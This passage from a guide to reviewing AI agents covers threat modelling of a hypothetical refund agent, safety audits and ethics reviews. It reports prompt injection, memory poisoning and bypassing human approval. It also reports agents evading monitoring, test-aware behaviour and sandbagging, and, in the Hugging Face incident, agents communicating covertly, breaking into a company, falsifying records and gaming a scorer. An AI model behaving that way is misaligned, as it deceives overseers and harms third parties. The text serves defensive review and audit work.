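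A common checklist for each boundary is STRIDE, named after six kinds of threat. The refund agent could face all of them:

- Spoofing: a stranger writes in a customer's name.
- Tampering: someone plants a false note in the agent's memory.
- Repudiation: nobody can prove who ordered a payment.
- Information disclosure: a reply contains another customer's address.
- Denial of service: a flood of mail uses up the computing budget.
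- Elevation of privilege: an outsider gains the agent's power to pay.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the source code of the agent OpenClaw, turns this into three practical questions: what attacker-controlled data crosses the boundary, what privileged operation can follow, and which component stands between them. For the refund agent's mail, the attacker controls the whole email, the privileged operation is a payment, and the only component between them is the language model, which the attacker is trying to influence.

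Memory makes hazards and attacks harder to trace. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, divides its system into eight trust zones and treats flows within a zone as secure. This assumption seems unsafe for an agent that keeps notes. If the agent saves a sentence from a stranger's email, the shop's own database now contains text written by a stranger. Reviewers should therefore track where text came from as well as where it is stored.

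The most urgent paths are those that combine untrusted text, private data and the power to act. The payment path is the obvious one. Another runs through the reply tool. A stranger writes to the agent, which searches the orders and sends back somebody else's address. A limit on payments would not prevent this, because no money moves.

After finding the paths, the reviewers rate the risk of each one. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) calculates risk scores, but high, medium and low are probably precise enough for a small product. Both the payment and reply paths deserve a high rating, since anyone can send an email and the agent can read every order. The path through the courier's agent might be medium, because fewer people can control what that agent sends. For each path, the team then removes it, narrows it, adds a check or accepts the risk. The team could narrow the reply path by having the tool send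 order details only to the address on the order.

### What the published lists and patterns add

Reviewers can start from an existing list of risks. OWASP (2025), an open community for software security, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 with input from more than 100 contributors. Its categories include goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. The list gives developers and buyers common names for the main risks, but they can't use it to determine which ones matter most for a particular agent.

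Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (April 2025) is based on a failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and the consequences. The company's red team separated failures new to agents, such as one agent impersonating another, from older ones that agents make worse, such as false entries in memory. This distinction can help a reviewer see where ordinary security experience may not be enough. Microsoft says two members of that team also sat on OWASP's expert review board, so agreement between the Microsoft and OWASP lists is weak evidence that either is complete.

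The third source, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, gives a rule for building agents. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The rule rests on the view that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models. In the refund agent, the model that reads the mail could be limited to filling in a form with an order number and a reason from a fixed list. Ordinary software would compare the form with the order record and pay only the original card. Hidden text could still make the model fill in the form wrongly, but it could not direct a payment to a thief. The agent would be less flexible, so a customer with an unusual complaint would have to wait for staff.

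The design rule is probably the best choice for a developer with time for only one of the three, because it closes a path even against attacks nobody has described yet. The lists help a reviewer notice the path but don't close it.

### What to check in each component

Bouke's *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examines 22 reports of incidents in which agents exceeded their limits. In 20 of them, the agent's environment allowed its action to take effect. That share may be inflated, because blocked attempts are less likely to be reported. Still, many of these failures depended on something a reviewer could have inspected. The checks below draw on the hazards Carlucci and colleagues describe and on Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which adds a year of attacks on deployed agents.

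- Tool permissions: The agent should have only the access its present task requires. The refund agent can read every order, although it needs only those of the customer who wrote.
- Identity and credentials: The agent needs an account of its own, so that staff can tell its payments from theirs. Reviewers should withdraw a permission and confirm that it really stops working, because a saved credential can outlive a change of policy.
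- Memory: Every note should carry its source and date, and staff should be able to delete it. Microsoft's testers needed only one successful injection to plant instructions that affected later sessions.
- Delegation: A message from another agent is a claim that needs checking. If the courier's agent reports a lost parcel, the refund agent should verify who sent the message and look up the tracking record. It should not accept the other agent's word that it may authorise refunds.
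- Approval points: People approve too readily when requests arrive constantly, and an agent can describe a risky action in harmless terms. The approval screen should take the amount, order and destination from the payment request itself, not from the agent's summary.
- Logs: The agent should have no means of editing its log, and staff should be able to read the original entries as well as automated summaries. A single log should link the email, the plan, the tool calls and the payment, since each step of a slow manipulation can look normal by itself.
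- Stopping and undoing: The stop control must work without the agent's cooperation and cancel payments already in the queue. Reviewers should also ask who may use it at night and how the shop would recover a wrong payment.

Approval points deserve particular attention because Microsoft's testers bypassed human approval more consistently than any other control. Microsoft describes the frequency as very high but gives no counts.

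Carlucci and colleagues assume that about 30 minutes pass before a person reviews a suspicious session. If the refund agent paid one refund a minute, it could pay out $3,000 in that time without exceeding its limit of $100 per refund. An hourly cap of $500 would reduce the possible loss to $500, but it would delay genuine refunds on busy days.

### Where reading a design falls short

Microsoft added seven categories to its taxonomy fourteen months after the first version. One covers attacks through what an agent sees on a screen, and another covers data that an attacker introduces early in a session to bias later steps. The company says its testing also disproved some of the original predictions. An STPA analysis can also be incomplete or wrong, because analysts choose the losses, the boundary and the controllers. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to identify different hazards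 from the same documents. A team can therefore consider every box in its table and still miss a hazard if the table was set up wrongly.

The running system also comes to differ from the diagram. Carlucci and colleagues used a second method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, to study how reasonable everyday changes can add up to a hazard. A shop might raise its refund limit for Christmas and forget to lower it. In March, staff might switch off an alert that has never caught anything, and by June they might be approving requests after a glance. No single change looks serious, but together they remove most of the protection the reviewers relied on. Switching to a new model can also create an immediate gap in the monitoring, because the developer tuned it to the old model. These patterns also come from documents, not from observing a company.

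Reviewers can catch some of this by comparing the diagram with the live settings: the tools the agent can call, its credentials, its limits and any exceptions. They should repeat the comparison whenever the agent gets a new tool, a new model or a higher limit, and at the regular reviews that Lu and colleagues recommend.

Even an accurate diagram contains little information about how the model tends to behave. It shows that the model can call the payment tool, but not how readily the model follows hidden instructions or whether it looks for a way round a blocked action. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method assumes that people and systems are doing their best, which is false if an agent deliberately evades its monitors. A strict payment tool makes the model's tendencies matter less. But when a customer reports receiving a broken lamp that the shop doesn't want back, there is no warehouse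 scan to check, so the model or a member of staff has to judge the claim. The developer has to test the model on such cases to find out how often it gets them right.

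## How a safety audit is carried out

Suppose the refund agent's developer has run such tests and tells buyers that the agent judges damaged-goods claims correctly 98% of the time and never pays a refund outside the shop's policy. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how an auditor would check those statements, and its steps suit a small product as well as a leading AI company.

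### The steps of an audit

The auditor and the company begin with a contract that sets out the scope, the aims and each side's duties. They list the claims the auditor will check and word each one so that evidence could refute it. For example, an auditor can check the claim that the agent paid no refunds last year without a returned item or a staff approval, but not the claim that "the agent is safe". The auditor also needs the right to widen the scope. Otherwise, an auditor whose contract covers only payments has no authority to investigate after noticing other customers' addresses in the agent's replies.

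The next step is to choose the criteria. For the refund agent, these might be the shop's returns policy, data protection law and the developer's own promise to investigate complaints. The choice is harder for the leading AI companies, because there are no detailed, generally accepted criteria for them. Current laws mostly require such a company to have a safety policy but leave much of its content open, so a company could write a weak policy and pass an audit against it. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results. Otherwise, an auditor could lower the pass mark from 98% to 94% after seeing a result of 94%.

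The auditor then needs access to the live system, its settings, the payment log, incident records and staff. The company should not be able to watch the auditor's tests, since a developer who saw the test emails could tune the agent to pass them. Auditors may have to work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops to protect its secrets. If the company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should count the refusal against it, as auditing standards in finance already provide.

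Auditors gather evidence from documents, interviews, logs and repeated tests, and can use each source to correct the others. For example, the developer's release checklist may require a security check before every update, but an engineer may mention in an interview that the December update was rushed, and the log may show that the check was done six days after the update. Auditors also repeat some of the developer's tests, add new ones, and confirm that the tested version is the one customers use.

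A sample of payments cannot prove that the agent never breaks the policy. An auditor who draws 300 payments at random and finds no violation can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all payments are violations. If the agent makes 20,000 payments a year, nearly 200 of them could still be violations. The auditor can get stronger evidence from a short program that compares every payment with the returns record. Damaged-goods claims need human judgement, so sampling is probably the only practical way to check them.

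The auditor writes up each finding with its evidence, severity and a recommended remedy, and sends the company a draft. The company may correct errors of fact and supply evidence that the auditor missed, but it may not rewrite the conclusions. For example, if the draft lists five payments without a return and the developer shows that staff approved three of them in a separate system, the auditor reduces the number to two. If the developer then argues that two is trivial, the auditor can print that opinion beside the finding.

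The final report should give the scope and any exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasons for them, and the recommendations. The company's board receives the whole report. Outsiders may get only a summary, in which case the auditor should confirm that it is fair.

The report should also name the changes, such as a new model, that would make its conclusions invalid. *Frontier AI Auditing* bases the timing of new checks on how fast each thing changes: once or twice a year for a company's management and safety culture, after each major release or incident for technical decisions, and continuously for settings that can change overnight. There is no agreement on how large a change must be before an audit lapses. From 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission a yearly outside audit, according to MINT Research's *Frontier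 AI Oversight and Governance*. A yearly audit alone would leave long gaps between checks on products that change every few weeks.

### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want audits of AI companies to cover four categories of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as criminals using a model for fraud or cyberattacks.
- Unintended behaviour, such as an agent that permanently deletes important files.
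- Information security, including theft of the model itself or of customers' data.
- Emergent social phenomena, meaning harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

The proposal compares its categories of harm with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The categories covered every entry except those that did little harm or did not involve the most capable general-purpose systems. This is only modest evidence that the categories are complete, because a database of reported incidents can't reveal a category of harm that nobody has noticed yet. The proposal deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills that they hand over to AI.

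An auditor's choice of criteria can exclude a category of risk. According to the proposal's comparison, the California and New York laws on advanced AI do not cover emergent social phenomena, while the EU's code of practice covers them partly. An auditor who checked only compliance with the two state laws could therefore report no problems at a company whose chatbot encouraged self-harm.

The proposal also calls for auditing the company as a whole, whereas most outside testing today examines one model. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways a sound audit of one part can mislead. An auditor may examine the best-known product while staff use an internal model with wider permissions. The company may change the product's settings after the test. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. And a company may protect its public service well but store the model on poorly guarded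 computers, where a thief could copy it and then run it without safeguards.

To avoid these errors, auditors would examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance (who makes decisions and how) together. Hardware matters because computing time the company can't account for may have gone into training an undisclosed model. On a smaller scale, the refund agent's developer could hide a version with a $5,000 limit and no payment guardrail, built for one large customer.

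### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much of a conclusion still depends on trusting the company. The cost estimates come from the proposal, which describes them as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | What the auditor still assumes |
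|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some internal information; interviews with key staff | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; about $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; safety documents and decision records; staff across departments | The samples are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
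| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; inspections of hardware and premises at short notice; several independent audit teams | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat, and well-studied encryption is sound |

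In an AAL-1 audit of the refund agent, the auditor would test the agent and accept the developer's word that the payment log is complete. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the developer's tests and compare the log with bank statements for a few months. At AAL-3, the auditor would see payments as they happened and could question anyone about them. At AAL-4, the records would have to come from a source the developer could not alter, and the auditor would check whether this was true.

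The first two levels can reveal mistakes and careless work, but they are less likely to expose fraud. AAL-3 should uncover most concealment. AAL-4 is meant for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can, such as two governments checking each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

An assurance level measures confidence in the audit's conclusion, so an audit can have a high level even if the auditor finds that a company's safeguards are poor. Buyers might easily misread "AAL-3" on a sales brochure as a safety rating, so the conclusion should always appear next to the level.

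### Why current practice stops at the first level

*Frontier AI Auditing* identifies AAL-1 as the highest level that audits had reached in practice as of December 2025. Most outside assessors had no more access than ordinary users. They usually tested a single model once, seldom looked at how the company made decisions, and often could not retest after an update. Companies took part voluntarily and could influence what assessors published.

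According to the proposal, a 2025 review by METR, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, was among the first assessments to reach AAL-1. METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work or oversight. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR did the same for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and other materials. METR agreed with the report's main conclusion that the risk of the model's misaligned actions substantially enabling a catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

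METR was less satisfied with the reasoning. It thought the model might have recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests and behaved better in them, which would make the results less informative. It also noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected that more had gone undetected. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before release would not have had that evidence and should have reached a more cautious conclusion.

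METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report, from 11 February and 3 March, and published a review of each. It recommends the first review, which covers the report as METR originally received it. Publishing both reviews sets a useful precedent for the correction step, because a company can improve its case in response to criticism while the original criticism stays public.

The proposal projected that AAL-2 would become practicable by mid-2026, given better protection for company secrets and agreed methods. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are harder to achieve. The auditor has to know that nothing important is missing, yet an employee can quickly switch off a safety feature or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. Even complete information can soon be out of date, so monitoring has to continue. The information that would reassure outsiders is also often what the company most wants to keep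 secret, a problem that also arises in arms control negotiations. Some cryptographic methods can prove a fact about a system without revealing the system, but they still need too much computing power for large models. The proposal's guess was early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, both only if serious investment began soon.

A trial in the summer of 2026 made some progress on secrecy. MINT Research describes how AVERI, an auditing institute that Brundage leads, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without showing Google the questions or receiving a copy of the model. Both sides approved the code in advance. The encrypted questions and model then went into a sealed area of a computer, and only AVERI could read and grade the answers. But AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because some of Google's code was closed to inspection and Google's own services confirmed that the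 sealed area was genuine. The model was also small enough to run on one chip. The method protects a test from leaking, but it can't show whether the company has another model it never mentioned.

### OpenAI's three forms of outside assessment

Much outside work falls short of a full audit but still produces evidence an auditor could use. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the company's external testing into three forms.

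In an independent evaluation, outside teams test an early version of a model with their own methods. They examined GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. Some tested versions with and without safeguards, and some read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. That text can reveal sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test.

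In a methodology review, outside reviewers examine the company's tests and results instead of running their own. OpenAI used this kind of review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. Malicious users can train such a model further, so OpenAI trained it as an attacker might, to find out whether it could reach the company's "High" danger threshold in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Few outside organisations could afford to repeat the experiment. Over several weeks, reviewers studied records of the tests and details of the training method, then sent recommendations.

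OpenAI says the recommendations changed the final version of the adversarial training. Its technical paper and the model's system card, the safety document published with a model, list the recommendations it adopted and give its reasons for rejecting the others. Outsiders can use that record to judge whether the company rejected anything important. The reviewers could find gaps in the method, but they relied on experiments that OpenAI had run. At AAL-2, an auditor would reproduce at least a sample of those experiments.

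The third form is subject-matter expert probing, in which specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and record their judgement in a survey. For OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, biology experts devised complete scenarios and tried them on a version of the model that would answer any request, even a harmful one. They scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. This method can capture practical knowledge that a fixed test lacks. But the experts estimated what a novice could do with the answers, which is weaker evidence than watching novices try.

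For the refund agent, an independent evaluator would write new attack emails, and a methodology reviewer would read the developer's test plan and results. A fraud investigator might spend a day sending the agent the kinds of stories that real fraudsters tell. If the budget covered only one of these, the independent evaluation would probably be best, since attack emails are cheap to write and the result does not depend on the developer's tests.

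### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closer to auditing a whole company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which covered the four weeks from 16 February. METR assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally, which outsiders normally can't examine. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR also used its own tests, published research and the results of a separate exercise. It reports that in this exercise one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities.

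The report concerns "rogue deployments", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people's knowledge or permission. METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions the agents are capable of, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. Separating them helps because each requires different evidence: capability tests for means, records of past misbehaviour for motive, and attacks on the monitoring system for opportunity.

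METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against attempts to find it and shut it down. It expected rogue deployments to become considerably more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its conclusion about the models of early 2026 is therefore a poor guide to later ones.

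The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR calls an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could influence it in other ways. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without public notice, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymise their non-public information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

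METR explains that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and it stands by its conclusions. The report therefore seems more useful for judging the industry than for judging any one company. A customer choosing between two suppliers would learn little from it, although METR may well have seen important differences between them.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Auditors can also investigate after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour, which led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment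 but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI proposed the last question.

The investigators received over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, together with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down.

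At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. This search could easily have missed agents that talked to the others but never joined the attack. After the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI searched for any use of the main message board and supplied the resulting 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had transcripts from the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other auditors could use the same check to test whether records are complete without relying only on the company's assurance.

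The report concludes that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate, about 700 of them joined the attack, and some falsified parts of their records. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and the investigators think this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. A company can check its own tests for impossible tasks, which is probably cheaper than most other precautions.

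One of the two main weaknesses of the findings is that the investigators could not read everything, since a single transcript often ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. GPT-5.6 Sol missed a large amount of data in one early chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and did not make clear that one plainly deceptive act was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could and expect that other errors remain. They found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

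The other weakness is the scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR says that no removal was important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. A more serious limit is that the investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its planned remedies, or how the behaviour arose in training. According to MINT Research's summary, OpenAI reports that complex cheating rose during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced the behaviour. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, although it may be the most useful thing to know for preventing another attack.

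The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR proposes companies log such incidents and trace the worst ones back to training and deployment conditions, ideally with independent researchers in charge.

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals of their own, proposes that outside assessors examine a model's training before anything goes wrong. Its proposal, which MINT Research also describes, has three levels of access. Assessors would first test versions of the model saved during training, then examine the training data and the model's behaviour in training, and finally review how the company responded to warning signs. Apollo proposes this because a tendency could appear midway through training and then become harder to detect in the finished model. In one of its experiments on an OpenAI model,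 which used a scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier saved version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a later one 87% of the time. An auditor with access only to the later version would not see that the rate had more than doubled during training.

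## How an ethics review is carried out

Ethics reviewers consider whether the shop should have handed refund decisions to software. A safety auditor could confirm that the refund agent follows the shop's returns policy without considering this question. Ethics reviewers also examine who bears the consequences of the agent's mistakes, what the people it deals with have agreed to, and whether those people can get a decision changed. Suppose the agent correctly applies a 30-day limit and refuses a refund to a customer who spent those 30 days in hospital. The auditor would find no fault, but an ethics reviewer would want to know whether anyone at the shop could still make an exception.

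### How much to delegate

Reviewers don't have to choose between approving an agent and banning it. They can also recommend a lower level of autonomy. On the scale that Mitchell and colleagues use, the refund agent could take five forms:

- Simple processor: the model summarises each email, and staff do the rest.
- Router: the model sorts mail into refunds, parcels and complaints, and fixed software handles each group.
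- Tool call: fixed software opens a refund case, and the model fills in the order number and amount.
- Multi-step agent: the present design, in which the model chooses its own steps.
- Fully autonomous agent: the model writes and runs new programs, such as one that refunds everyone who bought a faulty lamp.

Mitchell and colleagues considered 14 values and found three patterns. Some risks, such as false statements, come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy. Risks to privacy, safety and security grow as people give up control. More autonomy can both help and harm efficiency, since an accurate agent saves time but a long chain of errors takes time to untangle. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and concluded that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Their opponents reply that such systems could compensate for human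 error or help with problems such as climate change.

The boundary of the proposed ban is unclear. In their table, Mitchell and colleagues count any agent that writes and runs new code as fully autonomous, but elsewhere they add that the code must go beyond predefined constraints. The ban might or might not cover a coding agent confined to a restricted workspace. The scale also measures control rather than potential harm. A router that sorts welfare claims into "pay" and "refuse" is low on the scale but could do far more harm than a multi-step agent that books meeting rooms.

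A common compromise is to have a person approve what the agent proposes, but constant requests can turn approval into a formality. An employee who has to approve 400 refunds in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) gives the example of a tool that advises doctors. Its designers might promise that it will support doctors' judgement, not replace it, but reviewers could still ask what in the design prevents doctors from relying on it too much.

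A shop can test its approval step by mixing 20 requests that staff ought to refuse into a normal week's work. If staff approve 15 of them, the step catches only a quarter of such errors, and the reviewers shouldn't treat it as meaningful human control.

### The steps of a review

The first step is intake and triage, in which someone describes the system and decides how closely to examine it. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), staff must report a system for what the company calls a Sensitive Uses review if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) reports that the drug company AstraZeneca also considers how far a system makes decisions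 without human judgement. It seems best to consider both the stakes and the system's autonomy.

The refund agent would probably meet none of Microsoft's triggers, so a short review would be enough. It would need a full review if the shop also had it label customers as likely fraudsters and shared the labels with other shops, since a false label could harm a customer for years.

Triage also requires deciding which systems count as AI. AstraZeneca's internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians feared extra paperwork for methods they had used for years. The company settled on a list of examples, which shows that its rules cover an automated test that helps assign patients to groups in a clinical trial but not an ordinary statistical test in data analysis.

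The next step is stakeholder analysis, which identifies the people the system could help or harm. Many research funders ask applicants about the impact of their work, but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that the funders' wording tends to focus on public benefit, which gives applicants little incentive to mention harm. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), a panel that examines research proposals before the university releases the money, asks about harm directly. Applicants must consider society as a whole, groups within it, and people elsewhere in the world.

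In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report that early applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The panel therefore began to require applicants to give a strategy for reducing each risk and explain how the design puts that strategy into practice. Even so, in 26 of 35 smaller projects, panel members raised risks that the applicants had missed. A developer's own list of harms is a useful start, but others need to add to it.

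At least two ESR members read each proposal, one from the proposal's broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from one to five. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying or difficult cases. Applicants see the comments but not the scores, which serve only to sort the cases.

Open questions usually produce better evidence than a checklist. One of AstraZeneca's auditors told Mökander and Floridi that the richest information came from listening to the answers and following them up. For example, if a reviewer asks what happened to the last customer who appealed, the shop may discover that nobody has ever read the appeals inbox, whereas it will just say yes if asked whether customers can appeal.

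Reviewers then approve the project, set conditions or advise against it. Bernstein and colleagues describe a proposal for AI tutors that would try to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that the software might focus on the students who were easiest to keep engaged and neglect those most likely to drop out, who often come from poorer families. It also asked whether the tutors would replace teachers. The researchers agreed to assume that a teacher would be in the room, to test the system with diverse groups and to consult experts in educational equity.

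Conditions vary in strength. Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work and promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published. The panel accepted this, but the promise does not bind an employer who later buys the technology. A limit built into the sensor would offer more protection.

The last step is follow-up. The ESR requires researchers to report on their commitments each year. The refund agent's reviewers should check it again after the first month, and then whenever the shop gives the agent a new purpose.

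### Customers who never chose the agent

The refund agent's customers chose to buy from the shop, but they did not choose to have software judge their complaints. A sentence in the terms of sale is weak evidence of consent, because a customer who is owed money has no realistic way to refuse. The reviewers could require every reply to state that software wrote it and to offer a way to reach a member of staff that takes no longer than dealing with the agent. The agent also handles information about people who had no part in the purchase. The order records contain the addresses of people who received presents, and a complaint about a missing parcel may name the neighbour who signed for it.

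The two kinds of mistake also harm different people, since the shop loses money when the agent wrongly pays a refund and the customer loses money when it wrongly refuses one. The shop chose the agent and benefits from it, so it seems fair for the shop to bear most of the risk. The reviewers could therefore let the agent pay refunds on its own but have staff decide every refusal it proposes. If the agent proposes 120 refusals a month and each takes five minutes to check, staff will spend ten hours a month on them.

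Customers also need a way to contest what staff decide. An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision and has the authority to pay. Suppose 12 of the 120 refused customers appeal and nine of them win. The shop may still have made more than nine mistakes, because the other 108 may have lacked the time or confidence to object. The reviewers should ask it to re-examine a random sample of those 108 cases.

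The complaints staff are also stakeholders. Once the agent handles the simple requests, the staff may spend all day on the angriest customers. The reviewers should ask them about this before the shop decides how many staff to keep.

Reviewers could reasonably approve the agent on these conditions. They would have good reason to advise against the agent if the shop refused to staff the appeals, since customers would have no remedy for a mistake.

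### Four forms of review and their records

Stanford, Microsoft and AstraZeneca each hold the review at a different point in a project. A fourth approach, IEEE standard 7000, published in 2021, leaves the review to the people who design the product and gives them a process for dealing with ethical concerns as they work. The team describes how people will use the product, asks the people it will affect what they value, ranks those values and turns them into requirements. For the refund agent, respect for customers might become a requirement that the agent never accuse anyone of lying.

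| | Stanford's ESR | Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review | AstraZeneca's ethics-based audit | IEEE 7000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the funder releases a grant | During development, before release | A single audit, a year after the company published its principles | Throughout design |
| Reviewers | Academics from several disciplines | Company specialists | An outside professional services firm | The design team and the stakeholders it consults |
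| Criterion | Risks to society and plans to reduce them | Risks of high-impact uses | The company's own ethics principles | Values gathered for the product |
| Source of influence | The grant | Requirements set before release | A report to the company's decision-makers | The team's own requirements |

Stanford has published the most detailed results. In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals and asked 16 of them, including all six large ones, to respond to its concerns. It eventually supported all 41. This could mean the advice worked or the panel was lenient.

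In a survey covering 23 of the 35 smaller projects, 58% of respondents said the process had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. The programme's web page, Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a concrete change. One of these changes was substantial: an engineer studying wellbeing in buildings was considering making privacy the main research question. These are the researchers' own accounts, and Bernstein and colleagues did not measure their attitudes beforehand. A few had applied because they liked the idea of an ethics review.

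By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals. Stanford HAI reports that bias came up in 80% of the ESR's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. In one case, researchers who wanted a tool to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic realised that others could use it to design poisons. They consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the ESR. The ESR then began to develop its own guidance on misuse in biomedicine.

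Microsoft reviews finished products on a larger scale. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company carried out more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, over 30% of them related to agents. Its case notes say that Copilot's memory was reviewed under this process. They also describe Browse with Copilot, which performs tasks on websites. The developers tested it with realistic attacks that used hidden instructions, added several layers of protection and released it first as a preview with user controls.

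Reviewers can set specific conditions. Smart Impression is a Microsoft tool that drafts the summary of a radiologist's report. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the developers left it off by default, added a warning to check each draft, and required the radiologist's approval before a draft could be filed. These rules keep a person formally in charge, but tired radiologists may still approve drafts without really checking them. The planted-error test would suit this tool too.

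Microsoft's figures show how much reviewing it does, but not how often a review changes or stops a product. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that the company says it has declined to build and deploy certain applications. A yearly count of refusals, with reasons, would be more useful to outsiders.

AstraZeneca's audit in late 2021 took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, or 50 person-weeks, roughly four times as much work as the full architecture review described earlier. The auditors examined the company's procedures and selected projects through interviews and documents, but they tested no AI models. One employee wondered what the audit had to do with AI. The company had no full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on its business units to choose the projects. When they asked about the training data for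 a system that involved an outside partner, an employee had to admit that AstraZeneca had no access to it.

The prospect of the audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and set up procedures for following them. Mökander and Floridi did not measure any effect on the AI systems, and AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate. Their study is therefore good evidence of the practical difficulties of such an audit, but weak evidence that such audits protect anyone.

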